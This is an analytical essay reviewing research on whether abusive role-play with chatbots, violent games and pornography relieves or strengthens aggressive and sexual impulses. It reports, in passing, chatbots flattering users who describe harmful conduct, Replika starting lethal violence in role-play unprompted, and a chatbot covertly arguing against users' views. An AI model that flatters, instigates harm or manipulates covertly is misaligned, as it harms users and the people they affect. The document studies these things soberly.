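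Choking during sex is a specific act that a person could plausibly copy from pornography. A survey might well find that people who watch scenes of choking are more likely to choke a partner, but that would not establish where they learned it. They might have learned it from a partner or friends, or sought out the videos after trying it. A stronger study would ask people who had never choked a partner what they watched, then follow them to see who started. If choking increased across a whole generation after such scenes became common, pornography could explain the rise, but so could a change in fashion that affected both pornography and its viewers.

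A study could show that viewers copy acts from pornography without showing that they become more aggressive. Some couples agree to choking, and an act that both people want is not aggression, although it can still cause serious injury. Researchers would have to find out whether the other person consented, preferably by asking that person. Similarly, a chatbot user might learn an act from a role-play scene without learning to disregard consent, or might learn to disregard consent but do so in different acts.

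### Why no experiment can test this directly

Experiments could separate selection from effect, but no ethics committee would let researchers expose people to violent pornography to see who commits an assault. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of men commit a sexual assault in a given year and that a year of violent pornography raises this to 1.2 per cent. A trial would need about 43,000 men in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, and the exposure would cause about 85 assaults. Researchers would also have to intervene if they learned that a participant was about to attack someone, which would distort the results.

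Experimenters have therefore measured substitutes for sexual aggression. In a typical study from the 1970s to the 1990s, they randomly assigned men to watch violent pornography, nonviolent pornography or something else. They then gave the men a questionnaire about women or rape, or a chance to punish a woman who was working with the experimenter. Other studies asked men how likely they would be to harass someone if they could get away with it. Such experiments can show that pornography changes these substitute measures, but not that it causes real assaults. Surveys can ask about real assaults because these have already happened, but the researchers can't assign who watches pornography, which makes it harder to establish a cause.

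The older experiments also differ from ordinary use in ways that could make them understate or overstate the effect. Sessions were short, and researchers usually measured the effects within a week. The Government Equalities Office's review points out that participants did not masturbate, which is the most important part of the experience according to conditioning theories. On the other hand, in some experiments pornography increased aggression only if someone had provoked the participant first. One explanation is that leftover sexual arousal made the anger feel stronger. If so, the increase might fade within minutes, and another exciting film might have had the same effect.

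Attitudes are a more relevant proxy for sexual aggression than electric shocks are, but an effect on attitudes produces a smaller effect on behaviour. Burnay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between violent sexualised media and aggressive attitudes. If that correlation were entirely causal, and attitudes affected sexual aggression with a strength of 0.3 (an invented figure), the effect on aggression through attitudes would be 0.15 × 0.3, or about 0.045. An experiment could therefore find a real change in attitudes that makes very little difference to what people do.

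The review for the UK government concluded that there was an "influential relationship" between pornography and harmful attitudes and behaviour, though it accepted that the evidence could not establish a direct causal link. "Influential" suggests a cause, but the studies reviewed mostly support only an association. Ethics would rule out a decisive trial whether or not pornography causes harm, so the lack of one is not evidence that pornography is harmless.

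## Does acting out an impulse relieve it or replace the real act?

People who defend abusive role-play as an outlet may mean that it relieves the impulse (catharsis) or that it takes the place of a real act (substitution). Experiments give little support to catharsis, but most of them had people exercise or hit things rather than act out a story. The main evidence on substitution comes from studies of sex crime figures after pornography or broadband became available, and their findings contradict each other.

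Acting out an impulse might relieve it (catharsis) or replace the real act (substitution), and either could happen without the other. With substitution alone, a man who is furious with his partner might act out violence with a chatbot every evening and still be just as furious at bedtime, yet hurt her less often because he spends the evenings in another room. With catharsis alone, he might feel calm after each session and still abuse her the next day, because he uses violence to control her rather than to release anger. If the economists are right, violent films reduced violence through substitution, by keeping young men out of bars. That effect doesn't require viewers to leave the cinema feeling less aggressive.

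### The punching-bag experiment

The popular idea of catharsis owes a lot to Sigmund Freud. In this view, anger builds up like pressure in a sealed container, and people who never let any out eventually explode, so venting should reduce anger. *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002) tested this against a rival theory, in which memory links aggressive thoughts to one another. Acting on one thought then brings up the rest, so venting should keep anger going.

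Bushman had 600 students write a short essay on abortion. Each essay came back with terrible marks and an insulting comment, attributed to another student who did not exist. A third of the students then hit a punching bag while thinking about this critic and looking at a supposed photograph of them. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit and looking at a picture of someone exercising. The rest sat quietly for two minutes. All the students then rated their anger and did the noise-blast task against the critic.

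| Group | Average anger (scale of 15 to 75) | Average aggression (standardised score) |
|---|---|---|
| Sat quietly | 26.3 | -0.21 |
| Hit the bag, thinking about fitness | 27.3 | 0.01 |
| Hit the bag, thinking about the critic | 29.8 | 0.21 |

The students who thought about the critic ended up angrier and more aggressive than those who sat quietly (d of about 0.3 for both anger and aggression). Catharsis theory predicts the opposite, and Bushman concluded that venting makes anger worse.

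That goes slightly beyond the results. The students who hit the bag while thinking about fitness did not differ significantly in anger or aggression from those who sat quietly. Nobody sat quietly and thought about the critic, so the experiment can't show whether hitting the bag added anything to dwelling on the insult. A safer conclusion is that brooding about someone keeps people angry, and punching something at the same time doesn't help.

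After the insult, only 6 per cent of the male students and 1 per cent of the female students put hitting the punching bag first on a list of ten activities. People who engage in abusive role-play have chosen their outlet, and perhaps an outlet works better for those who want it. The online book *Psychological Self-Help* objects more broadly that hitting a bag in a laboratory is hardly what therapists mean by catharsis. That's fair, but it helps the defenders of role-play only if a session with a chatbot is closer to therapy than to hitting a bag, which would need its own evidence.

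The photograph may be the most useful part of the experiment for understanding role-play. A user who gives a character the name and habits of a former partner, then attacks it, is doing something close to what the angriest group did. A user who plays the villain in an invented story has no real person to brood about. If brooding is what makes people angrier, only the first user should come away angrier, and a study that grouped both kinds of user together could miss the effect.

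In a 1977 review that Bushman summarises, Geen and Quanty concluded that expressing anger can lower bodily arousal, but only when people direct it at the person who provoked them and don't expect retaliation. Attacking a substitute did not have that effect, and a chatbot is always a substitute, even though it won't really retaliate.

### How far does "no evidence for catharsis" reach?

Kjærvik and Bushman (2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants in *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*. They divided the activities into those that raise bodily arousal, such as running or hitting a bag, and those that lower it, such as meditation or slow breathing. They measured effects with g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. A negative g means less anger, hostility or aggression.

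| Activity | Number of effects | g (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All calming activities | 299 | -0.63 (-0.82 to -0.43) |
| All arousal-raising activities | 146 | -0.02 (-0.13 to 0.09) |
| Aggressive ones, such as kickboxing or paintball | 31 | -0.03 (-0.12 to 0.05) |
| Punching or kicking an object | 7 | -0.13 (-0.30 to 0.03) |
| Arousal-raising activities after a provocation | 23 | -0.07 (-0.34 to 0.20) |
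| Jogging | 17 | 0.71 (0.07 to 1.42) |
| Ball sports | 7 | -0.36 (-0.67 to -0.05) |

On average, venting had no clear effect, while calming down helped. The interval for aggressive activities leaves room for only a slight average benefit, which is evidence against catharsis. It also leaves room for only a slight average harm, which casts doubt on the 2002 claim that venting increases anger.

The effects of arousal-raising activities average -0.02 but vary widely. Kjærvik and Bushman estimate that the true effects have a variance of 0.32, or a standard deviation of about 0.57. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 38 per cent of them reduce anger or aggression by more than 0.2 and about 35 per cent increase it by more than 0.2. Jogging and ball sports both raise the heart rate, yet they had opposite effects. Kjærvik and Bushman guess that ball sports help because they involve play, which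 people enjoy, while jogging can be monotonous. If they're right, arousal may be a poor basis for predicting the effects of an absorbing fiction.

The studies also mostly tested people who weren't angry, although catharsis is supposed to help people who already have feelings to release. Only 23 of the 146 effects came from participants whom the researchers had provoked. Those 23 effects are the most relevant test, but their estimate is among the least precise, with an interval that runs from a moderate reduction to a small increase.

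Kjærvik and Bushman searched for studies of playing, writing, journalling and trolling, but none of the activities they give results for was a form of storytelling. The arousal-raising activities they list are sports, exercise and hitting things, and role-play might not belong in that category. A user typing alone may get more excited as the scene goes on, or may wind down.

Anger studies are also weak evidence about sexual impulses. Sexual desire usually subsides for a while after release, so a user may well feel at least brief relief after a sexual scene. The risk to other people depends on whether the desire returns weaker, unchanged or more closely tied to coercion, which researchers can't learn by measuring anger ten minutes after exercise.

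The evidence for calming activities is also weaker than the headline figure suggests. The effect was -0.68 when participants rated themselves, but only -0.10, with an interval that included zero, when someone else rated them, such as a parent or teacher. The self-ratings may be biased because people who have spent eight weeks learning to meditate know what result the researchers hope for. Among provoked participants, the effect was -0.22 and just missed statistical significance.

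The meta-analysis is good evidence that physical aggression does not generally reduce anger, but it did not test whether writing an abusive scene does. Recommending role-play as a way to get rid of anger therefore goes beyond this evidence, and the closest comparisons give no reason to expect it to work.

### Why players think that violent games calm them

Many players say that violent games help them let off steam. Kersten and Greitemeyer (2021), in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, suspected that these players were noticing a better mood and mistaking it for reduced aggression. In two studies, regular players filled in a short questionnaire before and after every gaming session for two weeks. In the first study, 258 people answered the opening survey and 156 answered the final one.

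Kersten and Greitemeyer found that playing the games improved players' moods. Players whose moods improved more were more likely to believe in catharsis, even after controlling for how aggressive they felt. Players tended to report more aggressive feelings after violent games than after other games in one study, but the violence of the game made no difference in the other.

Kersten and Greitemeyer call players' belief that violent games relieve aggressive feelings erroneous. Their data count against the idea that the violence itself brings relief, because violent games reduced aggressive feelings no more than other games did. But a player who reports feeling less angry after an hour of play could be right, even if any absorbing game would have had the same effect. The heavy players in a study by Lee and colleagues may be an example. Wagener and Melzer (2024) report that these players became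 less verbally and physically aggressive over six months of playing violent games, but suspect that games in general help people cope with stress.

People may also misjudge their state in the other direction. In *A Plague(d) Tale*, Wagener, Schulz and Melzer (2025) put 82 people through a stress test that involved holding a hand in ice-cold water while being watched, then had them play either a violent or a nonviolent passage of the same game. Those who played the violent passage said they felt more stressed and aggressive, while the others said they felt calmer. But heart rate and cortisol, a stress hormone, fell in both groups. Users' reports of how they feel after a violent scene can therefore contradict measurements of their arousal. The drop doesn't show that the violent passage relaxed anyone, because the body recovers from cold water without a game.

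Belief in catharsis could still influence who chooses violent media. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Fast and furious*, researchers led some volunteers to believe in catharsis and others to doubt it, then angered half of each group. The angry believers were much more interested in violent games, while the angry doubters were the least interested. Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024), in *Seeking solace, not catharsis*, did not manipulate beliefs about catharsis and found that frustration reduced the wish to play violent games, even among people who played them a lot. The two results are compatible if most frustrated people want something soothing and only those convinced that catharsis works want violent games.

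If the same is true of chatbots, telling people that abusive role-play is a healthy outlet would attract angry users to it, which would add to the selection effect in any survey. These users might sincerely report that it helps.

### Venting to a chatbot

*AI as your ally* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether venting to a chatbot makes people feel better. Its 150 participants vented in two ways, a week apart and in varying order. According to Singapore Management University, they recalled a frustrating experience with another person, then either talked about it for ten minutes with the chatbot My AI or typed their thoughts into a Word document. Anger, frustration and fear were lower after the chatbot than after the document. Sadness and stress did not differ significantly, and participants did not feel they had more social support.

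This preregistered result favours one kind of venting, so it is too simple to say that venting never works. But the trial compared venting to the chatbot with writing alone, which may have left people brooding like the students with the photograph. The chatbot could have helped just by changing the subject or suggesting another way to see the quarrel. The trial had no group that did something unrelated, such as a crossword, so it can't show whether venting to the chatbot was better than not venting.

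In a later experiment, reported in *Emotional support through AI*, Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026) told some of their 279 participants that they were venting to a chatbot and others that they were venting to a person. A chatbot wrote the replies in both cases, with light editing to make the "person" convincing. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in the two groups. People don't seem to need to believe that a human is listening to benefit. However, everyone in the experiment vented, so some of the improvement may have come with time.

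In these trials, participants told a chatbot about their anger but did not act it out on one. That limits what the trials can show about abusive role-play, although its defenders may cite them as the closest that chatbot research has come to testing catharsis. A chatbot that sympathises with someone after a quarrel has a very different role from one that plays the other person in the quarrel and gets hurt in the story. Both trials also measured feelings soon after the conversation, and neither measured how participants then treated the person they had complained about. Either trial would therefore count it as a success if someone left a ten-minute chat calmer but more convinced that a partner was to blame.

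### Sex crime after pornography became available

Substitution is harder to study than catharsis because the outcome is an act that didn't happen. Researchers have looked for substitution in crime figures from places where pornography or the internet became available at a known time.

Defenders of pornography cite the Czech case most. Communist Czechoslovakia banned pornography, but after 1989 it became legal and common. *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic* (Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss, 2011) found that recorded rape did not increase afterwards and that recorded child sexual abuse fell. Three other studies looked at what happened as the internet spread and made pornography much easier to get.

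| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and colleagues, Czech Republic | Pornography became legal after 1989 | No rise in rape, fall in child sexual abuse |
| Kendall, United States | Internet access spread at different speeds | Fall in rape |
| Bhuller and colleagues, Norway | A public programme extended broadband, 2000 to 2008 | Rise in rape and other sex crimes, no change in child sexual abuse |
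| Nolte, Germany | Broadband reached most households by 2005 to 2008 | No change in rape, fall in child sexual abuse |

The Czech comparison is the weakest of the four. The police, the courts, the economy and people's willingness to report crimes all changed in the same few years, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from those of pornography. It is still some evidence against a huge increase in sex crime, unless reporting collapsed at the same time.

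*The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* (Nolte, 2017) explains that Kendall compared American states and allowed for their fixed differences. This removes the effects of anything about a state that stays the same, such as its geography, but not the effects of things that changed along with internet use. If states that were getting richer went online sooner and crime was falling there anyway, the fall would look like an effect of the internet.

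The Norwegian and German studies tried to solve this by comparing places that got broadband early or late for reasons unrelated to crime. In Norway, a public programme had too little money to connect everywhere at once. In Germany, broadband ran over telephone lines laid out in the 1960s, and households more than about 4,200 metres from the local distribution point could not get it without costly building work. Those distribution points were placed before internet pornography existed, so a village just beyond the limit is a good comparison for one just inside it.

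The two studies with these stronger designs still had different results. *Broadband Internet* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2012) found a substantial increase in reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes in Norway. Nolte found no effect on rape in Germany but a reduction in child sexual abuse.

The size of the German reduction is hard to believe. Nolte's main estimate is that each extra percentage point of households with broadband access prevented 0.059 recorded cases of child sexual abuse per 10,000 people. Access rose from zero to 84 per cent of households, which would have prevented about five cases per 10,000. But the actual rate was about one per 10,000 both before and after, so if the estimate held everywhere, recorded abuse would have risen about sixfold without broadband. More likely, the estimate is too large or applies, at best, to small differences between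 villages near the limit.

Nolte's figures also show the problem with before-and-after comparisons. From the late 1990s to 2005–2008, the average rate of recorded child sexual abuse rose slightly and recorded rape doubled. Someone who applied the Czech method to these figures would conclude that broadband had increased both.

Changes in reporting could distort any of these results. Suppose that 1,000 offences happen each year and victims report 10 per cent of them, so the police record 100. If offences fall to 900 but victims report 15 per cent, perhaps because they have found advice online, the police record 135. Recorded offences would rise by 35 per cent even though actual offences fell by 10 per cent. Using convictions instead helps only a little, because more reports usually lead to more convictions.

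Bhuller and colleagues examined individual reporting behaviour, police investigations and charges, and found nothing to suggest that reporting explained the Norwegian increase. Nolte reasoned that if the internet made reporting easier, victims would report more cases with weak evidence, which would change the share of cases that the police solve. That share did not change. Nolte's other checks gave weak signs that broadband had increased reporting, which would mean that abuse fell by more than the recorded figures show. Both sets of checks are reasonable, but they rely on data about people who contacted the police.

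Broadband also affects who meets whom, because it can help offenders find victims or keep people at home. Bhuller and colleagues treat this "matching effect" as separate from any change in people's inclination to offend. They conclude that this inclination probably increased, "possibly as a result of increased consumption of pornography". That explanation is uncertain because broadband also brought dating sites, chat rooms and much else. Nolte looked for a matching effect and found that broadband did not reduce overall crime, which would have fallen if people were simply staying at home. *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime Offenses*, a later version of the German study, concludes that neither matching nor reporting explains the fall.

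In Germany, recorded cases of illegal pornography rose as broadband spread, which Nolte takes as evidence that some potential offenders viewed such material instead of abusing a child. Even if they did, this substitution is not harmless, because making images of child sexual abuse requires abusing a child. A fall in local abuse cases could therefore accompany more abuse elsewhere, which local crime figures would not include.

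Together, the four studies cast doubt only on two strong claims, that easier access to pornography always leads to a surge in sex crime and that it reliably prevents it. They provide even less basis for predicting the effects of abusive role-play, because broadband mostly brought people ordinary pornography. Even if that material did replace some sex crime, this would not show that scenes of coercion do the same. The surveys of individual men described in the previous section find a stronger link with sexual aggression for violent pornography than for ordinary pornography.

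### Dolls and fictional material

The argument over substitution is most heated when it concerns people with a sexual interest in children. Some of them never offend and want help to avoid offending. The proposed substitutes are childlike dolls and fictional material, such as drawings or text, made without involving any child. This excludes computer-generated images made from photographs of real children or with a model trained on images of abuse.

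The argument for prevention is that a sexual interest in children rarely goes away, so a person needs some way to live with it. An outlet that involves no child might reduce the temptation to offend, the demand for images of real abuse, and the distress and isolation that make self-control harder. Diamond and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the Czech figures. They suggested that artificially produced material might serve as a substitute, but did not approve of using real children.

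The argument for escalation is that repeated sexual reward strengthens the interest it is attached to. On this view, using a doll or a story is practice that makes the fantasy more vivid, weakens the user's inhibitions and supports the belief that children can welcome sexual contact, until the substitute is no longer enough. In *Exploring the Implications of Child Sex Dolls*, a review for the Australian Institute of Criminology, Brown and Shelling (2019) found no evidence that dolls prevent abuse and thought it reasonable to assume that they might make it more likely. They inferred this risk from research on related subjects rather than from following doll owners.

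Most of the direct evidence comes from surveys of volunteers. *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls* (Harper and Lievesley, 2022) compared doll owners with non-owners among about 200 people attracted to children. Owners reported less sexual preoccupation and less arousal to hypothetical abuse situations, which is consistent with the prevention argument. But they also scored higher on sexual objectification and expected more enjoyment from sexual contact with a child, which fits the escalation argument.

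The survey can't show whether the dolls caused any of these differences. Owners may be less preoccupied because the doll satisfies them, or people who are less preoccupied may be more willing to settle for a doll. The dolls may have led owners to expect more enjoyment, or people who already expected more may have been more likely to buy one.

The way researchers find participants adds to the problem. People who answer an anonymous survey about owning a doll often have a stake in the results, because lawmakers in several countries have banned the dolls or considered doing so. People who have abused a child have good reason not to take part or not to admit the abuse. Police records have the opposite bias and probably make owners look more dangerous than they are, because they cover owners whom the police were already investigating or whose parcels customs officers stopped.

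Even a real preventive effect might not reduce the total amount of abuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 people with this interest would abuse a child if they had no substitute. If access to one stopped a fifth of them, it would prevent 10 people from offending. But if it also led just over 1 per cent of the other 950 to offend, that would add about 10 offenders and cancel the benefit. Because most of the group would not have offended without the substitute, escalation among a small percentage of them could outweigh prevention among a much larger percentage of the rest. A survey of owners can't establish either percentage because it doesn't show what the same people would have done without the substitute.

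## What changes when the medium answers back?

In an abusive scene with a chatbot, the user writes part of the action and the character reacts to it. This could make role-play more influential than a film or a game. Old experiments suggest that people who improvise a part change their attitudes more than people who listen. The evidence that taking part makes people more aggressive is much weaker, and small virtual-reality studies suggest that playing the victim may have the opposite effect to playing the abuser.

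*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) is a philosophical paper on who is responsible when chatbot use leads to harm. It compares chatbots with novels and games, and the table below extends that comparison to film and pornography.

| Feature | Film | Violent game | Pornography | Chatbot role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the act | The filmmakers | Developers set the options and the player chooses | The producers | The user and the chatbot together |
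| Whether the victim responds | Only as filmed | With programmed reactions | Only as filmed | In words that depend on what the user wrote |
| Whether content adapts | No | Within the game's rules | Only through the choice of what to watch next | With every message |
| Memory across sessions | None | Saved progress | None in the film itself | Often recalls earlier chats |
| End point | The credits | Levels or missions, though some online worlds never end | The end of the video | None built in |
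| Other people present | Often | Often, especially online | Usually not | Usually not |

### Writing the act instead of watching it

Under the General Aggression Model, playing a violent game should teach more aggression than watching one, and games also reward players for violence. *Experimental Study of the Differential Effects of Playing Versus Watching* (Polman, Orobio de Castro and van Aken, 2008) tested this with 56 Dutch children aged 10 to 13. Some played the fighting game Tekken 3 for 15 minutes, some watched another child's game on a screen, and some played a nonviolent game. At the end of the day, classmates reported who had hit, teased or frightened others during free play, and whether those children had meant it as a joke.

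Boys who had played the violent game were more aggressive than boys who had watched it, but this comparison involved only eight players and ten watchers. The players were not significantly more aggressive than boys who had played the nonviolent game, and girls' results did not differ between the groups. Nobody watched a nonviolent game, so the difference among boys could come from playing any game rather than from taking part in violence. Polman and colleagues also mention three earlier studies that found no difference between playing and watching, though they think at least some of these used poorly matched material. Burnay and colleagues' pooled results for sexualised media didn't show a larger effect for games than for films either. Together, these findings only weakly support the idea that interactive violence does more harm than violence people watch.

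The evidence is better for attitudes. In 1954 the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had students improvise a talk in favour of a position from an outline, while other students listened. On two of three topics, the speakers moved further towards the position than the listeners did, an effect psychologists call self-persuasion. In a follow-up two years later, students who improvised changed their opinions more than students who read a script aloud.

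Like those students, chatbot users improvise, but the students were making arguments, and a user who plays an abuser may only describe what the character does. Self-persuasion seems more likely if the character justifies the abuse, for example by blaming the victim, because the user then has to think of reasons. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to write the same scene with or without the justification.

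*Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways habits might carry over from one setting to another. One is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people can reduce by changing the belief. Fiction should weaken this mechanism. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. Students who got one dollar later rated the task more highly than students who got twenty, presumably because twenty dollars was reason enough to lie. Knowing that it was only a story may give a role-player a similarly good excuse.

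The other mechanism is self-perception, in which people infer their attitudes from what they do. Knowing that a scene is fictional offers less protection here. A user who chooses the same coercive scene every night may conclude that they want coercion, even though they know nobody was hurt.

### Does rehearsing a fantasy predict acting on it?

Someone who returns to a scene is also rehearsing a fantasy, but violent fantasies are too common to predict much by themselves. In a survey Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets published in 1993, most of the American students had imagined killing someone.

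Research on sexual fantasies comes closer to the question. In a 2009 survey by Kevin Williams and colleagues, nearly all the male students reported at least one fantasy that the researchers classed as deviant. Men with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness and impulsiveness, were the most likely to have acted on such fantasies. The revised confluence model, described earlier, treats aggressive fantasies as central even after accounting for callous traits. The two are compatible if fantasies add to the risk mainly in men who have little else to restrain them.

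Neither position shows that rehearsal makes a fantasy more dangerous. A man who has already coerced a partner may fantasise about coercion more because of what he did. As with pornography, researchers would need to measure the strength of people's fantasies beforehand, then compare those who role-played them with a chatbot to those who had equally strong fantasies but did not. Controlling only for personality would leave out the most important difference, how much each person already wanted the scene.

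### Taking the victim's part

Rehearsal might also make people more careful, depending on the part they play. In 1965 Janis and Leon Mann asked young women who smoked to act out a visit to a doctor who tells them they have lung cancer. The role-players, who had practised being the person who suffers the consequences, cut down on smoking more than women who only listened to a recording of such a session.

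Virtual reality allows a similar test with violence. In *Offenders Become the Victim in Virtual Reality* (2018), Sofia Seinfeld and colleagues gave 20 men with a record of domestic violence the virtual body of a woman. A virtual man then verbally abused and threatened them. Before the session, the men were worse than other men at recognising fear in women's faces, and they improved afterwards. This is encouraging, but some of the improvement might have come from repeating the test, because no offenders went through a different virtual scene for comparison. The study also did not measure whether the men became less violent.

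A later experiment by Solène Neyret and colleagues (2020) had a better comparison. It put men in a virtual bar. Some took the position of a woman being harassed by a group of men, others took the position of a man in that group, and a control group saw the bar empty. A week later, virtual men urged each participant to give electric shocks to a virtual woman taking a memory test. Participants who had been in the woman's position gave about half as many shocks as those who had been in the group, and the control group fell in between. The woman who received the shocks was virtual, so the experiment does not show how the men would treat a real woman. But it is unusually relevant to abusive role-play because men who experienced the same scene later behaved differently depending on the part they had played.

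Playing a victim with a chatbot may not increase every user's empathy. The researchers designed their scenes to make abuse unpleasant. A user who writes a dark romance can make the abuse exciting and have the abuser reform at the end, which might teach the user to tolerate abuse instead. Studying users who switch parts within a scene would be especially informative, since nobody seems to know which part influences them more.

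### A character that reacts

If a chatbot character shows fear or pain, the user may stop, or may find it rewarding because they wanted that reaction. A character who welcomes the abuse could teach the user that nobody minds it, as performers in pornography could. Whether the character's response discourages or encourages abuse therefore depends on what the response is and what the user hopes to see. No study seems to have varied the response while measuring what users hoped to see.

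Commercial chatbots tend to agree with and flatter users, which is known as sycophancy, and this may make them more likely to give the response the user wants. Gu and colleagues cite research in which eleven AI models affirmed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described manipulative or harmful behaviour. They think this agreement rewards users for communicating in a demanding way, because users get results without courtesy or compromise.

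That research was about how chatbots judge what users say they have done, not how they play a character. A character can resist, weep or leave while the chatbot still follows the user's directions. To measure sycophancy in role-play, researchers would have to check whether abuse in the story has consequences that the user did not request. They would also have to check what happens if the user deletes the reply and requests another, which many services allow.

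Zhang and colleagues, whose collection of Replika screenshots came up earlier, offer a useful way to describe the chatbot's contribution. They distinguish four roles:

- **Perpetrator:** the chatbot starts the harmful behaviour and carries it out.
- **Instigator:** the chatbot starts it by encouraging the user or making it seem normal.
- **Facilitator:** the user starts it and the chatbot joins in or helps.
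- **Enabler:** the user starts it and the chatbot approves or fails to object.

In most abusive role-play the chatbot is a facilitator, but its role can change within a few messages. In one example, a user wrote only that their character had fallen to the ground, and Replika responded with lethal violence that plainly shocked the user. A study that attributes the whole scene to the user would miss this change in the chatbot's role.

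Zhang and colleagues found harmful chatbot behaviour in about 29 per cent of the excerpts. Physical aggression accounted for 8 per cent of the harmful cases, and most of it occurred in role-play. Because the excerpts came from posted screenshots, these figures don't measure how often Replika behaved this way. The posts date from 2017 to March 2023, and some of the abrupt violence may have occurred because cruder models produced replies that didn't follow from the scene. The study's classification of harmful behaviour should stay useful for longer than its percentages. But it describes what the chatbot did, and the study did not measure any effect on how users treated other people.

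### What do the persuasion experiments add?

By 2026 there was strong evidence that a chatbot can change minds in a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. On questions of British policy, AI moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the issues and prepared in advance. In another experiment, AI increased donations to a children's charity by about 21 pence out of a possible pound, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

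The effects mostly faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Timing may explain part of that gap, if the researchers measured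 opinion soon after the open conversation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that months of exposure add up to a large change.

Neither of these experiments tested anything like abusive role-play, though each side of the debate could cite one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues trace AI's advantage to the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when they limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An abusive scene contains hardly any checkable claims, so if it changes the user, it probably does so through what the user practises, feels or comes to see as normal.

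The chatbots in these experiments also had a position to argue, and the covert one deliberately opposed the user's view. In role-play, the chatbot usually goes along with what the user wants, so it is more likely to strengthen an existing inclination than to change the user's mind. An experiment on changing people's minds could miss that effect. These experiments measured opinions and small donations, not how participants treated a partner.

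Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a political message to the reader nor delivering it through a dialogue made it much more persuasive than a single generic message. This counts against the assumption that content becomes far more powerful just because it adapts to the user. But a tailored role-play might affect users by keeping them interested for longer, which a comparison of single messages would not detect.

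What users believe about their partner can matter too. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion with a language model that they believed was either an AI or another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. The same passivity might lead users to accept where a chatbot takes a scene, but it might not, since people who role-play are used to steering the story.

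Trust in a chatbot does not always change behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung et al., 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. A study of role-play that measured only how real or compelling the character felt would therefore be weak evidence of what users go on to do.

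### Memory, endings and other people

A chatbot that remembers earlier sessions lets a user mistreat the same character for months. This matters for predicting partner abuse because controlling someone involves a pattern of rules, punishments and reconciliations over time, which shooting games don't have. If rehearsal has an effect, a long relationship with one character should be better practice for control than a series of unrelated scenes.

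Memory might also make users feel responsible for the character. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that appeared to come from teenagers. It argues that responsive replies, a shared history and the sense of another mind can make a relationship feel mutual. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation or grief. Guilt could restrain a user who plays the abuser, and a sense of obligation could keep someone in a scene they no longer enjoy. Because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, their sample shows that such feelings occur but not how common they are.

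Voinea and colleagues argue that a novel's ending gives the reader time to reflect and leave its mood behind, whereas a chatbot is always available. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. The most predictable result of having no end point is more exposure. More exposure may not change anyone, as the covert-persuasion experiment suggests.

Most abusive role-play also happens without anyone else present. A friend in the room might object to a scene or laugh at it, and the user would learn something from either reaction about what other people accept. Evidence from games is limited. *The Effect of Online Violent Video Games on Levels of Aggression* compared online and offline play among 101 people and did not find that playing online strengthened the violent game's effect on aggression. Online opponents are also a poor substitute for a disapproving friend. Users who share their scenes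 on a forum do have an audience, but mostly of people with the same interest.

### Why role-play might have less effect

Text has no visible injuries or audible screams, so if harm depends on vividness, role-play in text should have less effect than film or pornography. In *Violent or competitive?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 90 Chinese adolescents violent material as text, video or a game, then asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how spicy they would make a stranger's meal. The average was 4.9 after video, 3.5 after text and 3.1 after the game.

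The comparison is rough because the text and the video both showed a parent hitting a daughter, while the game was the cartoonish Plants vs. Zombies. Also, nobody had to eat the meal, and the paper is inconsistent about whether each participant saw one medium or all three. A 2016 experiment by Robert Lull and Brad Bushman used better-matched material and supports the same conclusion. A violent game left players angrier in 3D than on a flat screen, apparently because they felt more present in it. But chatbots can also use a voice or a moving image, which would weaken this argument.

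Users can also stop, rewrite or redirect a scene, and many are clear that it is pretence. Voinea and colleagues compare role-play to children's make-believe, in which people can feel strongly without believing anything false. They quote a woman who likened her chatbot relationship to reading romance novels. Character.AI displays a notice that everything its characters say is made up.

But Voinea and colleagues call chatbot fiction "leaky", because the companies have weakened the usual boundaries. The conversation looks like any other in a messaging app, and the character may mention the user's real job or family. Gu and colleagues expect habits to carry over more easily between settings that people see as alike.

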